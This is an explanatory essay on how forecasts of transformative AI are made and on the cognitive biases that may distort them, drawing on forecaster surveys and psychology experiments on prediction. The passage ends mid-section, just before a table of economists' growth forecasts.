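# Biases in expert and public forecasts of transformative AI

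## What a forecast of transformative AI is and why the evidence is thin

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined the term in roughly this way in 2016. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is defined by capability and refers to a machine that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all intellectual work. People have tried to predict when such machines will arrive since at least 1972, when Donald Michie polled the participants of a lecture series at University College London. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) counted eleven more surveys from 2006 up to the time it was written. No respondent has seen the event before, and there are few outcomes so far to check the answers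 against. It is therefore hard to tell good forecasts from bad ones, and researchers disagree about how the bad ones go wrong.

### Which event?

Survey forecasts depend heavily on what respondents are asked to predict. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report on the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a repeated survey of published AI researchers. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to exclude tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

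In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey begun in 2025, about AGI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. Panellists forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists.

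ESPAI's HLMI and LEAP's AGI are different events, and either could arrive without the other. Surgery and house wiring count toward HLMI but not toward LEAP's AGI. HLMI must cost less than human labour, whereas LEAP's AGI may cost several times as much. HLMI could also remain unreleased in a laboratory, while LEAP's AGI has to be on sale. If software did all office work superbly but no robot could rewire a house, LEAP's definition would be met and ESPAI's would not. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also uses the term "HLMI", but for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work.

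Transformative AI is a different event from HLMI and AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), distinguishes when a capability first exists, when it spreads into products and workplaces, and when it starts to measurably affect productivity, jobs or security. HLMI requires only that the capability exists, LEAP's AGI requires a product on the market, and transformative AI requires the effects. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045 may both be right. Researchers also define "transformative" differently. Gruetzemacher and colleagues require AI to replace people in at least half of economically useful work, while others require a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

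### A forecast is a curve

A full forecast of transformative AI is a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that it will have arrived by then. The median is the year when the curve reaches 50%, and the 10% and 90% points are defined the same way. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might put the 10% point at 2030, the median at 2045 and the 90% point at 2100. The median is 15 years after the 10% point but 55 years before the 90% point, so this forecaster allows for a long delay. A headline that gives only "2045" leaves out both that possibility and the 10% chance of arrival by 2030, which may matter more to a government than the median does.

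The curve need not reach 100%. If someone sees a 20% chance that the event never happens, their curve levels off at 80%. The LEAP organisers handled this by splitting their AGI question in two, asking first for the probability of AGI before 2100 and then for the likely years if it does arrive by then. Suppose a panellist answers 80%, with a median of 2050 if AGI arrives before 2100. The panellist's chance of AGI by 2050 is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Their overall probability reaches 50% later, when the conditional curve reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. Quoting 2050 as the even-odds date therefore makes the forecast seem earlier than it is.

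Other teams have treated "never" less carefully. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of years and probabilities from each respondent. Half of the respondents supplied years for set probabilities and half supplied probabilities for set years, and this difference in wording affects the answers. The team then fitted a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, to each person's pairs and averaged the curves. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it cannot represent a belief that the event may never happen. Gruetzemacher and colleagues let people write any number of years and interpreted anything above 5,000 as "never". Fifteen of their 164 completed responses contained at least one such answer. The team left those answers out of the numerical analysis because "never" cannot be averaged with a number, so the resulting curves describe only the people who expect the event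 at some point.

### Why the evidence is thin

For ordinary questions, a forecaster can start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. An insurer pricing fire insurance, for example, can count how many fires occurred among millions of houses. AGI has never been built, so a forecaster must first choose a set of other cases to count (a "reference class"), and people dispute which set is right.

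The choice of reference class matters a good deal. If the class is changes on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, there have been two in about twelve thousand years, a rate below 2% per century. A critic can reply that almost none of those centuries had research laboratories, so including them lowers the rate for no good reason. If AI belongs with electricity and other general-purpose technologies, a large effect looks likely but slow. Sarma and colleagues recount that productivity gains in American manufacturing trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. They also give the case against the comparison. Software spreads over existing networks, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable system might speed up its own adoption. The historical record doesn't settle which class to use, so two careful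 people can start from very different rates.

Feedback on these forecasts is also slow. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained. After a few hundred days, the forecaster can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. It should have rained on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance. AGI forecasts can't yet be checked this way because AGI is a single event that hasn't happened, and good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to a long-term, vague one.

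Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried to address the problem with four questions about milestones that could plausibly occur within three years. Two were about self-driving cars reaching successive levels of automation by the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. But four questions are far too few to show whether someone is well calibrated. A person whose 70% forecasts come true only half the time would still see three or more out of four come true in nearly a third of such tests, and would then look well calibrated.

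Because forecasters can't yet observe the real outcome, they track benchmarks, which are standard tests that yield a score. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Researchers introduced MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, in 2020, when the language model GPT-3 scored about 43%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, and later models scored so close together in the high 80s that the exam could hardly distinguish them. High scores may also reflect test questions that leaked into the training data. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which experimenters removed answer options from MMLU questions and GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing options 57% of the time. Even a score unaffected by leaks doesn't show how much paid work a firm would give the model. Forecasters can therefore build a good record of predicting benchmark scores without anyone learning how relevant that record is to forecasting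 AGI.

A good theory could partly make up for thin evidence, as orbital mechanics lets astronomers predict an eclipse without records of past ones. The closest equivalent in AI forecasting is a family of models that estimate when computers will have enough processing power to match some anchor, often the human brain. But estimates of the brain's capacity span orders of magnitude, and people who start with different assumptions about it tend to keep them after seeing a model's output. Forecasts can also alter the outcome. The chip industry came to use Gordon Moore's observation about its pace of progress as a planning schedule, and optimistic AI forecasts may likewise attract money and talent.

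### Bias, scatter and honest disagreement

Bias is error that leans in a consistent direction. Scatter is error that falls on either side at random. The difference matters because averaging removes only the scatter. Write a forecaster's answer as

answer = true year + b + e

where b is a lean that everyone shares and e is the forecaster's private error, zero on average. If the private errors are independent, averaging n answers shrinks their typical size by a factor of √n and leaves b untouched. ESPAI's 2023 question on HLMI drew 1,714 answers, enough to cut independent scatter about fortyfold. If all those respondents leaned ten years too early, their average would still be ten years too early. And independence is generous. AI researchers read the same papers and watch the same product launches, so some of what looks like private error is common to them all.

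Forecasters can disagree without either kind of error. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, split the total variation in the panel's forecasts into the uncertainty within each person's forecast and the spread between people's forecasts. Neither measures bias. A forecaster who bases a forecast on the industrial revolution and one who bases it on electricity may arrive at dates decades apart, even if both reason correctly.

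One missed forecast proves very little, because a single outcome can only refute a forecast of 0% or 100%. Suppose someone gives an event a 10% chance by 2027 and it happens in 2027. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. The outcome is some evidence in favor of a rival who said 50%, since that forecast gave it five times the probability, but it cannot show whether the person who said 10% was biased, careless or unlucky.

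A case for bias requires many forecasts that miss in the same direction, preferably about independent outcomes. Such outcomes are hard to find in AI. If progress happens to be fast for two years, forecasts about twenty different benchmarks can all turn out too low. Those twenty misses are then much closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty.

### Where the forecasts come from

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran ESPAI in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The group invites people who published in leading AI conferences and journals during the previous year. In 2023 it drew on six such venues, and 2,778 researchers took part, 15% of those contacted. AI Impacts paid participants for taking part, whether or not their forecasts prove accurate.

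The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. Subject experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity, including AI, over several months. Rewards for accuracy can work only on questions whose answers will be known soon, since nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it.

A superforecaster is someone with a top record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions about world events. Most earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The rest earned it on Good Judgment Open, a public site for geopolitical forecasts.

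LEAP's first three waves drew 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The organisers sought out experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited authors and staff of leading AI companies. Experts with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement concerned with directing resources toward improving the world, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues reweight the answers to correct for uneven response rates. Panellists receive a fee for each survey and can win prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules, which are formulas that make honest reporting the best strategy.

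Public opinion surveys reach a broader population but mostly ask for something other than a forecast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which the choices were "too fast", "about right" and "too slow". These answers express attitudes, so no later event can show whether they were accurate. Pollsters who pay respondents typically pay them for taking part rather than for accuracy.

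Participants on forecasting platforms such as Metaculus are self-selected. The platform publishes a combined forecast and scores participants after each question resolves, meaning that a stated rule has settled the outcome. Because staff must be able to apply that rule, their definition of "AGI" is usually narrower than the broad idea and probably easier to reach.

Critics of these forecasts disagree about what goes wrong. Some argue that thin evidence pushes people toward extreme and stereotyped pictures of the future. Others think that people who concentrate on AI overlook the wars, laws and recessions that will shape the same decades. Forecasters have long been accused of predicting transformative AI too early, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, argues that nearly everyone has recently expected too little progress. Several of these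 errors could occur together. For example, a person may underestimate next year's benchmark results and still expect AI to transform the economy too soon. Other critics suspect that the forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded, and some would prefer that nobody attach a probability to an AI catastrophe at all.

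## The case that thin evidence makes forecasts extreme and stereotyped

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that when people know little about a case, they tend to predict the outcome that best matches their impression of it, even if that impression is a poor guide, rather than rely on what usually happens. If AI forecasters do the same, their forecasts will be too extreme and will cluster around a few familiar stories. Their dates will tend to be too early if a new model impresses them and too late if it doesn't.

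### Predictions as extreme as impressions

*On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973) reports a pair of experiments in which participants read descriptions of college freshmen, attributed to a counsellor who had interviewed the class. One group only evaluated the descriptions, estimating what percentage of the class would come across as more able. Another group predicted where each freshman would stand in the class at the end of the year. Prediction is harder, because an interview can mislead and a lot can happen in a year, so the predictions should have been closer to the middle of the class than the evaluations, but they were about as spread out. When the descriptions consisted of five adjectives, the standard deviation of each participant's answers averaged 25.7 percentile points in the evaluation group and 24.0 in the prediction group. With paragraph-length reports,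 the averages were 22.2 and 21.4. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Experience does not seem to correct this. Kahneman and Tversky also asked officers on an Israeli Army selection board to predict candidates' final grades in officer school, in over 200 cases. The officers knew of research showing that their predictions correlated only about 0.2 to 0.4 with later results. Even so, their predicted grades were distributed almost exactly like the real ones, except that they predicted too few failures.

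The statistical remedy is to pull each prediction back towards the average, and to pull harder when the impression is a weaker guide. If impressions and outcomes have the same average and the same spread, then

best estimate = average + r × (impression − average)

where r is the correlation between impressions and outcomes across comparable cases. Suppose, purely for illustration, that comparable technologies took 40 years to arrive on average. A dazzling demonstration gives a forecaster the impression that AGI is 10 years away, and such impressions have a correlation of 0.3 with the actual waits. The best estimate is 40 + 0.3 × (10 − 40) = 31 years. Anyone who answers "10 years" has treated r as if it were 1. A forecaster whose impression was 70 years should answer 49.

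The correction moves the centre of the forecast but hardly narrows it. With r at 0.3, the remaining standard deviation is √(1 − 0.09), or about 95%, of the original. If the waits in the comparison class had a standard deviation of 20 years, the corrected forecast of 31 years would still have one of about 19 years, so "31 years, give or take five" would also be overconfident.

For AI, nobody knows either number the formula needs. The average wait depends on the choice of reference class, which is disputed. Estimating the correlation would require a long record of people's impressions of comparable technologies and how those technologies turned out. A forecast of 10 years therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster made the error, because they may have started from a much shorter average or have good grounds for trusting their impression. Kahneman and Tversky avoided this problem by giving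 two groups the same descriptions but different tasks, which is harder to arrange for a real forecast.

### Striking evidence and plentiful evidence

Tversky and Dale Griffin later studied which features of evidence sway people. In a 1992 theory, they distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, from its weight, meaning how much of it there is or how credible it is. A glowing reference from someone who met the candidate once has high strength and low weight. Tversky's 1990 report to the US Air Force's research office, *Decision Under Conflict*, includes an early version of the experiments.

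In the simplest experiment, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times in five, without knowing which side. They saw various samples of spins and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads, with a $20 prize for the most accurate student. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of heads by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If the odds start even, the probability depends only on how many more heads than tails come up. Three heads in three spins gives odds of 1.5³, about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. Ten heads in 17 spins gives the same probability, because heads are again ahead by three. The students' median answers were 85% for the three spins and 59.5% for the 17.

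| Sample | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 heads, 0 tails | 77% | 85% |
| 5 heads, 0 tails | 88% | 92.5% |
| 10 heads, 7 tails | 77% | 59.5% |
| 11 heads, 6 tails | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 heads, 14 tails | 88% | 60% |

Across all the samples, the proportion of heads influenced the answers nearly six times as much as the number of spins did, although the two should have counted equally.

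A system that suddenly solves a famous problem is a little like three heads in three spins of a coin, and a mixed record over thousands of ordinary office tasks is more like 19 heads in 33. If AI forecasters behave like Tversky's students, they will change their forecasts too much after the sudden success and too little after the mixed record. The theory therefore predicts extreme forecasts only when the evidence is striking and scarce, and forecasts that are too moderate when it is plentiful but undramatic.

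In most laboratory tasks of this kind, however, people revise their beliefs too little. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that this is because earlier experiments mostly used highly informative evidence. They suggest that people usually know which way evidence points but not how strong it is, so people treat most evidence as moderately strong. As a result, people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. The study's 500 participants saw one card and judged which of two decks it came from. When the decks were almost alike, so that the card revealed very little, participants reacted as if it were about twice as informative as it was. When the decks differed sharply, they reacted too little.

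Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern among basketball fans, in betting on about 260,000 sporting events, and in roughly 20 years of option prices on the S&P 500 share index. The beliefs implied by option prices about where the index would stand on a given date moved back and forth more than the news justified when that date was months away. In the last two weeks, the excess movement disappeared or reversed. An AGI forecast looks more like an option months from expiry, since most days' news reveals little about 2045.

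The market test used by Augenblick and colleagues doesn't require knowing the right probability. A yes-or-no forecast at probability p has uncertainty p × (1 − p). If a forecaster updates rationally, the squared changes in the forecast add up, on average, to the uncertainty removed. For a forecast that starts at 50% and ends in certainty, that average is 0.25. Each swing of 20 percentage points adds 0.04, so seven swings add 0.28, which is above the average. One such forecast could be chance, but a large set of them would suggest overreaction. They did not apply the test to technology forecasts.

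How much people overreact also depends on the question they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, told participants about imaginary firms that were either good, with monthly share-price growth averaging 100, or bad, with growth averaging 0. After seeing one month's figure, participants judged how likely the firm was to be good. In a separate part, they forecast its growth in the next month. The two answers should match, because a 70% chance of a good firm implies expected growth of 70. But people overreacted in 24% of their judgments about the firm and 54% of their growth forecasts. In a fifth of the forecasts, they answered 100 after a good figure or 0 after a bad one, as if they were certain which kind of firm they had. In another 12%, they repeated the figure they had just seen.

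Forecasting AI's effects is much closer to the second task than to the first. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) also presents a model that predicts overreaction when the environment is complex and the signals are noisy, which describes AI fairly well. On balance, the newer work makes overreaction to AI news more plausible than the older laboratory record would. It also suggests that people will underreact to AI news that turns out to be very informative.

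### Stock futures and added detail

Kahneman and Tversky call the underlying habit representativeness, which means judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. One of their examples is Tom W., a fictional graduate student who needs order and whose mechanical writing has the occasional corny pun or flash of sci-fi imagination. More than 95% of 114 psychology graduate students thought Tom W. was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although a separate group had estimated that 7% of graduate students were in computer science and 20% in humanities and education. The psychology students' rankings of how likely he was to be in each field correlated 0.97 with a third group's rankings of how closely he resembled the typical student in that field. Yet the psychology students guessed that predictions based on personality tests like those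 behind the sketch would be right only 23% of the time.

Writing about AI offers a few stock futures that could serve as stereotypes, like that of the typical computer scientist. They include a utopia run by wise machines, human extinction, and "just another technology" like the smartphone. A forecaster who judges by resemblance will pick whichever one fits the latest impression. Seeing a model write fluently on any subject brings to mind the superhuman mind of fiction, and seeing one botch a simple instruction brings to mind an oversold gadget. The forecaster will neglect mixed futures, such as one in which AI remakes drug discovery but hardly changes construction. There are so many of these that together they could be more probable than any of the stock ones.

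This application to AI is an extrapolation. In the original paper, Kahneman and Tversky expected people to make better use of base rates when the outcomes are points on a scale with no stereotypes attached, so a question about economic growth in 2040 should produce less stereotyped answers than a choice between named futures. Even with described scenarios, the tendency towards extreme forecasts is evidently not overwhelming, since LEAP's panellists considered a moderate scenario the most likely.

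Resemblance also makes detailed stories persuasive. A and B together can never be more probable than A alone, but adding B can make a story fit people's expectations better. Judging the combination more likely than one of its parts is the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), tested 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

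No analyst in Istanbul contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. Perhaps the longer version reminded people of a route to a breakdown that the others had failed to imagine. But people also judge the more detailed option likelier when they see both. In a well-known problem about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of activism, 89% of 88 undergraduates ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". Still, most students picked the correct argument in a betting version of the problem when Tversky and Kahneman showed it to them next to the tempting one.

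Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. Each plausible event added to a month-by-month narrative such as the AI 2027 scenario can make the story more believable, but it also makes the full story less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The final outcome may be much more likely than that, because it can also come about in other ways.

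The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this research to threats to humanity in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006). He warned that vivid, specific threats draw attention and money away from defences that would work against many threats. In an experiment he cites, business students about to travel to Bangkok offered an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but $7.44 for the same insurance on the whole trip, which includes that flight. In his essay *Burdensome Details*, he advises futurists to ask how they could possibly know each detail.

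Detailed reassurances have the same flaw as detailed threats, so Yudkowsky does not conclude that people overrate catastrophe. If humanity is safe only because five separate safeguards will all hold, the reassurance is also a conjunction. Extinction can happen in many ways, so its probability is the chance that at least one of them occurs. If there are seven independent dangers, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 52%, and people tend to underestimate such totals. The same habit can therefore lead people to overestimate the chance of each vivid catastrophe and underestimate the chance of catastrophe overall.

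### Multiplying down to almost nothing

Breaking a forecast into steps and multiplying their probabilities is the standard way to avoid the conjunction fallacy, but it can also produce an extreme forecast. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI and had finished near the top of several forecasting competitions. The essay defines "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, deployed at scale. It lists ten conditions and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have been met.

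| Condition, by 2043 | Probability given the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
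| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The probabilities would have to average about 79% for their product to reach 10%. They consider two ways the method could mislead.

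Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps does not require the steps to be independent, but each probability must assume that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose there is an equal chance that AGI is easy, with each of ten steps having a 95% chance of success, or hard, with each having a 65% chance. Any single step then has an 80% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 11%. But the true probability of completing all ten is the average of 0.95¹⁰ and 0.65¹⁰, about 31%. The 11% figure is too low because it keeps every step at 80%, even though early successes are evidence that AGI is easy. After a run of them, the forecaster should be almost sure that it is easy and give the later steps nearly 95%.

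Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did condition each step on the success of earlier ones. They assumed much faster construction of chip factories and much cheaper chips than they would otherwise expect. They also raised their probabilities of war and regulation, because governments and rivals would react to the approach of AGI. The second adjustment is reasonable, since success at one step can make a later step harder.

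The other possible error is to overlook parallel routes. If AGI could arrive without one of the listed conditions, that condition doesn't belong in the chain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their steps assume no particular algorithm. A critic might still question whether AGIs must learn faster than humans, since a firm could train one system slowly and then copy it. The robot condition follows from their definition of AGI, and LEAP's definition, which covers only non-physical work, would not require it. Removing both conditions raises the estimate only from 0.4% to 1.7%.

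Bias in the same direction across all ten numbers changes the result far more. If each condition is half as likely to fail as the table implies, the result is 12%, thirty times the original 0.4%. Ten guesses by the same two people in the same frame of mind could easily share a bias that large. The calculation is useful for finding where people disagree, but the guesses behind it are much too rough to support a figure as precise as 0.4%.

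The LessWrong essay *Overconfident Pessimism* describes a looser version of the same mistake. It reports that eminent scientists would agree that the future is very hard to predict, then say that a particular technology was more than 50 years away. Ignorance should widen a forecast in both directions, so someone who claims to know little about the future can't also set a firm earliest date. Wilbur Wright, for example, recalled saying in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the Wrights flew in 1903. Readers objected that such examples are hand-picked and that nobody had counted the pessimistic predictions that came true. The author accepted the second point and withdrew the charge of overconfidence against those scientists, but not the charge of inconsistency. People's 80% ranges typically contain the truth only 30% to 40% of the time, and the essay passes on a remedy, which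 is to ask for the low end and the high end in separate stages. This raised the figure to nearly 60%.

### From students and coins to AI

Almost all the measurements supporting this view come from studies outside AI, in which participants judged students, coins, imaginary firms, ball games and share prices. The work on AI, including Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's calculation, consists of arguments rather than experiments on forecasters.

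There is some reason to expect the laboratory results to carry over to forecasts of AGI. The Israeli officers and the analysts in Istanbul were experienced and working in their own fields, and Fan and colleagues found suggestive evidence of the same shortcuts in surveys of professional economic forecasters. But Kahneman and Tversky had many students to compare, so they could show that predictions were too spread out, whereas AGI is a single case. A wide spread of dates across forecasters may come from exaggerated impressions or from different reference classes, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

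An experiment could test whether AI forecasters allow for weak evidence. In another of Kahneman and Tversky's studies, participants predicted people's fields of study from short personality sketches. One group was told that such predictions were right about 55% of the time, and another that they were right about 27% of the time. The second group was less confident, with an average stated probability of 0.56 against 0.70 for the first, but its rankings were no closer to the base rates. In an AI version, researchers could give two groups of forecasters the same benchmark results and the same average wait, then tell one group that benchmarks had predicted economic impact well in the past and the other that they had predicted it badly. The second group's dates should lie closer to the average. No one has directly tested this for AI forecasts. There also appears to be no AI counterpart of the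 Istanbul experiment, in which one group estimated the chance of an outcome and another estimated the chance of the same outcome with a plausible cause attached.

### Two-peaked forecasts

Some people's forecasts put most of the probability on the best and worst futures and very little in between. An undated essay, *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, traces this shape to a simplified story popular on LessWrong, in which someone builds an immensely powerful AI. If its builders have solved the problem of giving it the right goals, the result is close to utopia, and if they haven't, everyone dies. A forecast based on this story has one peak where humanity achieves near 0% of the future's potential value and another where it achieves near 100%.

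The essayist expects a future more like the present, a compromise among many parties. Weaker AIs will probably have changed the world, and made it more resilient, before any system could permanently disempower humanity. AI abilities are also uneven, so a system that is superhuman at mathematics need not be superhuman at anything else. The essayist thinks AI will likely be fairly easy to align with human wishes, which shrinks the lower peak, but doubts that humanity will then pursue extremely ambitious moral goals, which shrinks the upper one. These are reasons to expect a different future, but they don't show that people who see two peaks have fallen for a stereotype.

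Those people can also reasonably reply that some processes have extreme outcomes. When one infected traveller arrives in a town, a contagious disease may die out after a few cases or may infect a large share of the residents. A forecaster who predicted a medium-sized outbreak because that is the average would be predicting the least likely result. The regression formula doesn't rule out two peaks either. It gives the best single number under squared error, so if the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 100, it gives 50, even though 50 never happens.

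The shape of a forecast is not enough to show bias, and neither is the very wide spread in estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. The case for two peaks needs a mechanism that pushes outcomes toward opposite extremes, as contagion does. One candidate is an AI that speeds up its own improvement so much that it, or whoever controls it, soon controls everything else. The essayist's case for outcomes in the middle depends on that mechanism being weak or slow. Two forecasters can disagree about this without either judging by resemblance. It would be stronger evidence of bias if a forecaster conceded that the mechanism was doubtful but kept both peaks at the same heights.

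## The case that forecasters attend to AI and neglect everything else

Focalism is psychologists' term for overweighting the event one has in mind and neglecting whatever else will shape the outcome. Unlike judging by resemblance, it can lead forecasters to misjudge AI's effects even when they are right about its capabilities. Growth, jobs and daily life also depend on laws, wars, ageing populations and how quickly firms reorganise, and someone who has just been thinking hard about AI may give these too little weight.

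### Football fans and Californians

The original experiments were about happiness. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, asked 88 football fans at two Virginia universities to predict how happy they would be after a game between their teams, which was a month or two away. The students made predictions for both a win and a loss, covering the hours after the game and each of the next seven days. About half of them first filled in a "diary" for a day just after the game, a task the experimenters presented as a separate study. They estimated how long they would spend on ten activities, such as classes, studying and meals, and then wrote down what they would be doing each hour of that day. The diary group expected the result to affect their happiness less over the first three days after the game than the other group did. They also expected to think about the game less.

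Two years later, fans at the same universities rated their happiness on the Mondays and Tuesdays after games. They were no happier after wins than after losses. When some of them listed what had been on their minds that day, only three of 283 answers mentioned the game.

Wilson and colleagues tested whether the diary made predictions more accurate by following 27 student fans through a single game, which their team won. On a nine-point scale, students who had not filled in the diary predicted that they would be 1.43 points happier than usual the next day, but were 0.14 points less happy. The diary group predicted a gain of 0.08 points and were 0.54 less happy. The average overestimate was 1.57 points without the diary and 0.62 with it. With so few students, the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.10), so there is only weak evidence that a diary makes predictions more accurate,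 despite good evidence that it makes them more moderate.

Another experiment tested why the diary works. The students imagined a fatal accident in space, and some first filled in a diary that listed only neutral activities, such as cooking. This diary moderated their predictions as much as one that mixed pleasant, unpleasant and neutral activities. So the diary seems to work by reminding people that their attention will be elsewhere, rather than by suggesting other feelings that would cancel out the first.

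Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, studied the closely related error of giving too much weight to a real difference. They surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in California. Some students rated their own life satisfaction on a scale from −5 to +5, and others rated the likely satisfaction of a similar student at another of the universities. Californians and Midwesterners rated their own satisfaction almost equally, 0.01 points apart. But Midwesterners predicted a gap of 0.57 points in California's favour, and Californians predicted 0.64.

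Californians were about four points happier with their winters, as the students expected, but winter weather hardly affected how satisfied people were with their lives as a whole. Schkade and Kahneman conclude that "Nothing that you focus on will make as much difference as you think." They add in a footnote that the problem is less severe when the thing in focus really is important. This may well apply to AI.

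### From happiness to the economy

A forecaster might picture a system that can do everything an accountant does and conclude that accountancy firms will soon need very few accountants. Before that happens, firms must buy the system, connect it to their clients' records, retrain their staff and settle who pays when a tax return is wrong. Regulators must permit all this. Meanwhile, a change in tax law or a recession could also alter the demand for accountants. A forecaster who overlooks these things will expect too large an effect too soon, whether they hope for growth or fear unemployment.

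A simple formula shows how much the omission can matter. If AI makes a share s of a process k times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

new time = old time × (1 − s + s/k)

Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time to release a new software feature, and planning, reviewing and testing take the rest. An AI that writes code ten times faster cuts the coding share from 40% to 4%, so the total falls to 64% of what it was. The team can then release about 1.6 times as many features, whereas a forecaster who thinks only about the coding would expect ten times as many. Even if coding took no time, the team could release less than 1.7 times as many.

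In practice, the rest of the process may also slow down. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million records of work at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

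These results show that a forecaster who ignored code review would be wrong, but not that forecasters do ignore it. The claim that focalism distorts AI forecasts is an inference from studies of other subjects. Wilson and colleagues suggest that focalism also makes people underestimate how long tasks will take, and suspect that it is worse for the distant future, but they did not study forecasts of technology. Schkade and Kahneman began with a question closer to AI, whether people overestimate how much a changed climate would reduce future generations' happiness because they underestimate people's ability to adapt. But their experiment compared life in different places, not at different times.

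### Growth under slow and rapid progress

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public to forecast the US economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed it, so the economists and AI experts may be unusually interested in the subject.

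Participants read three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant and can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that would take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Participants forecast economic growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, both overall and under each scenario. The medians below come from 64 of the economists, 47 of the AI experts, 35 of the superforecasters and 261 members of the public.

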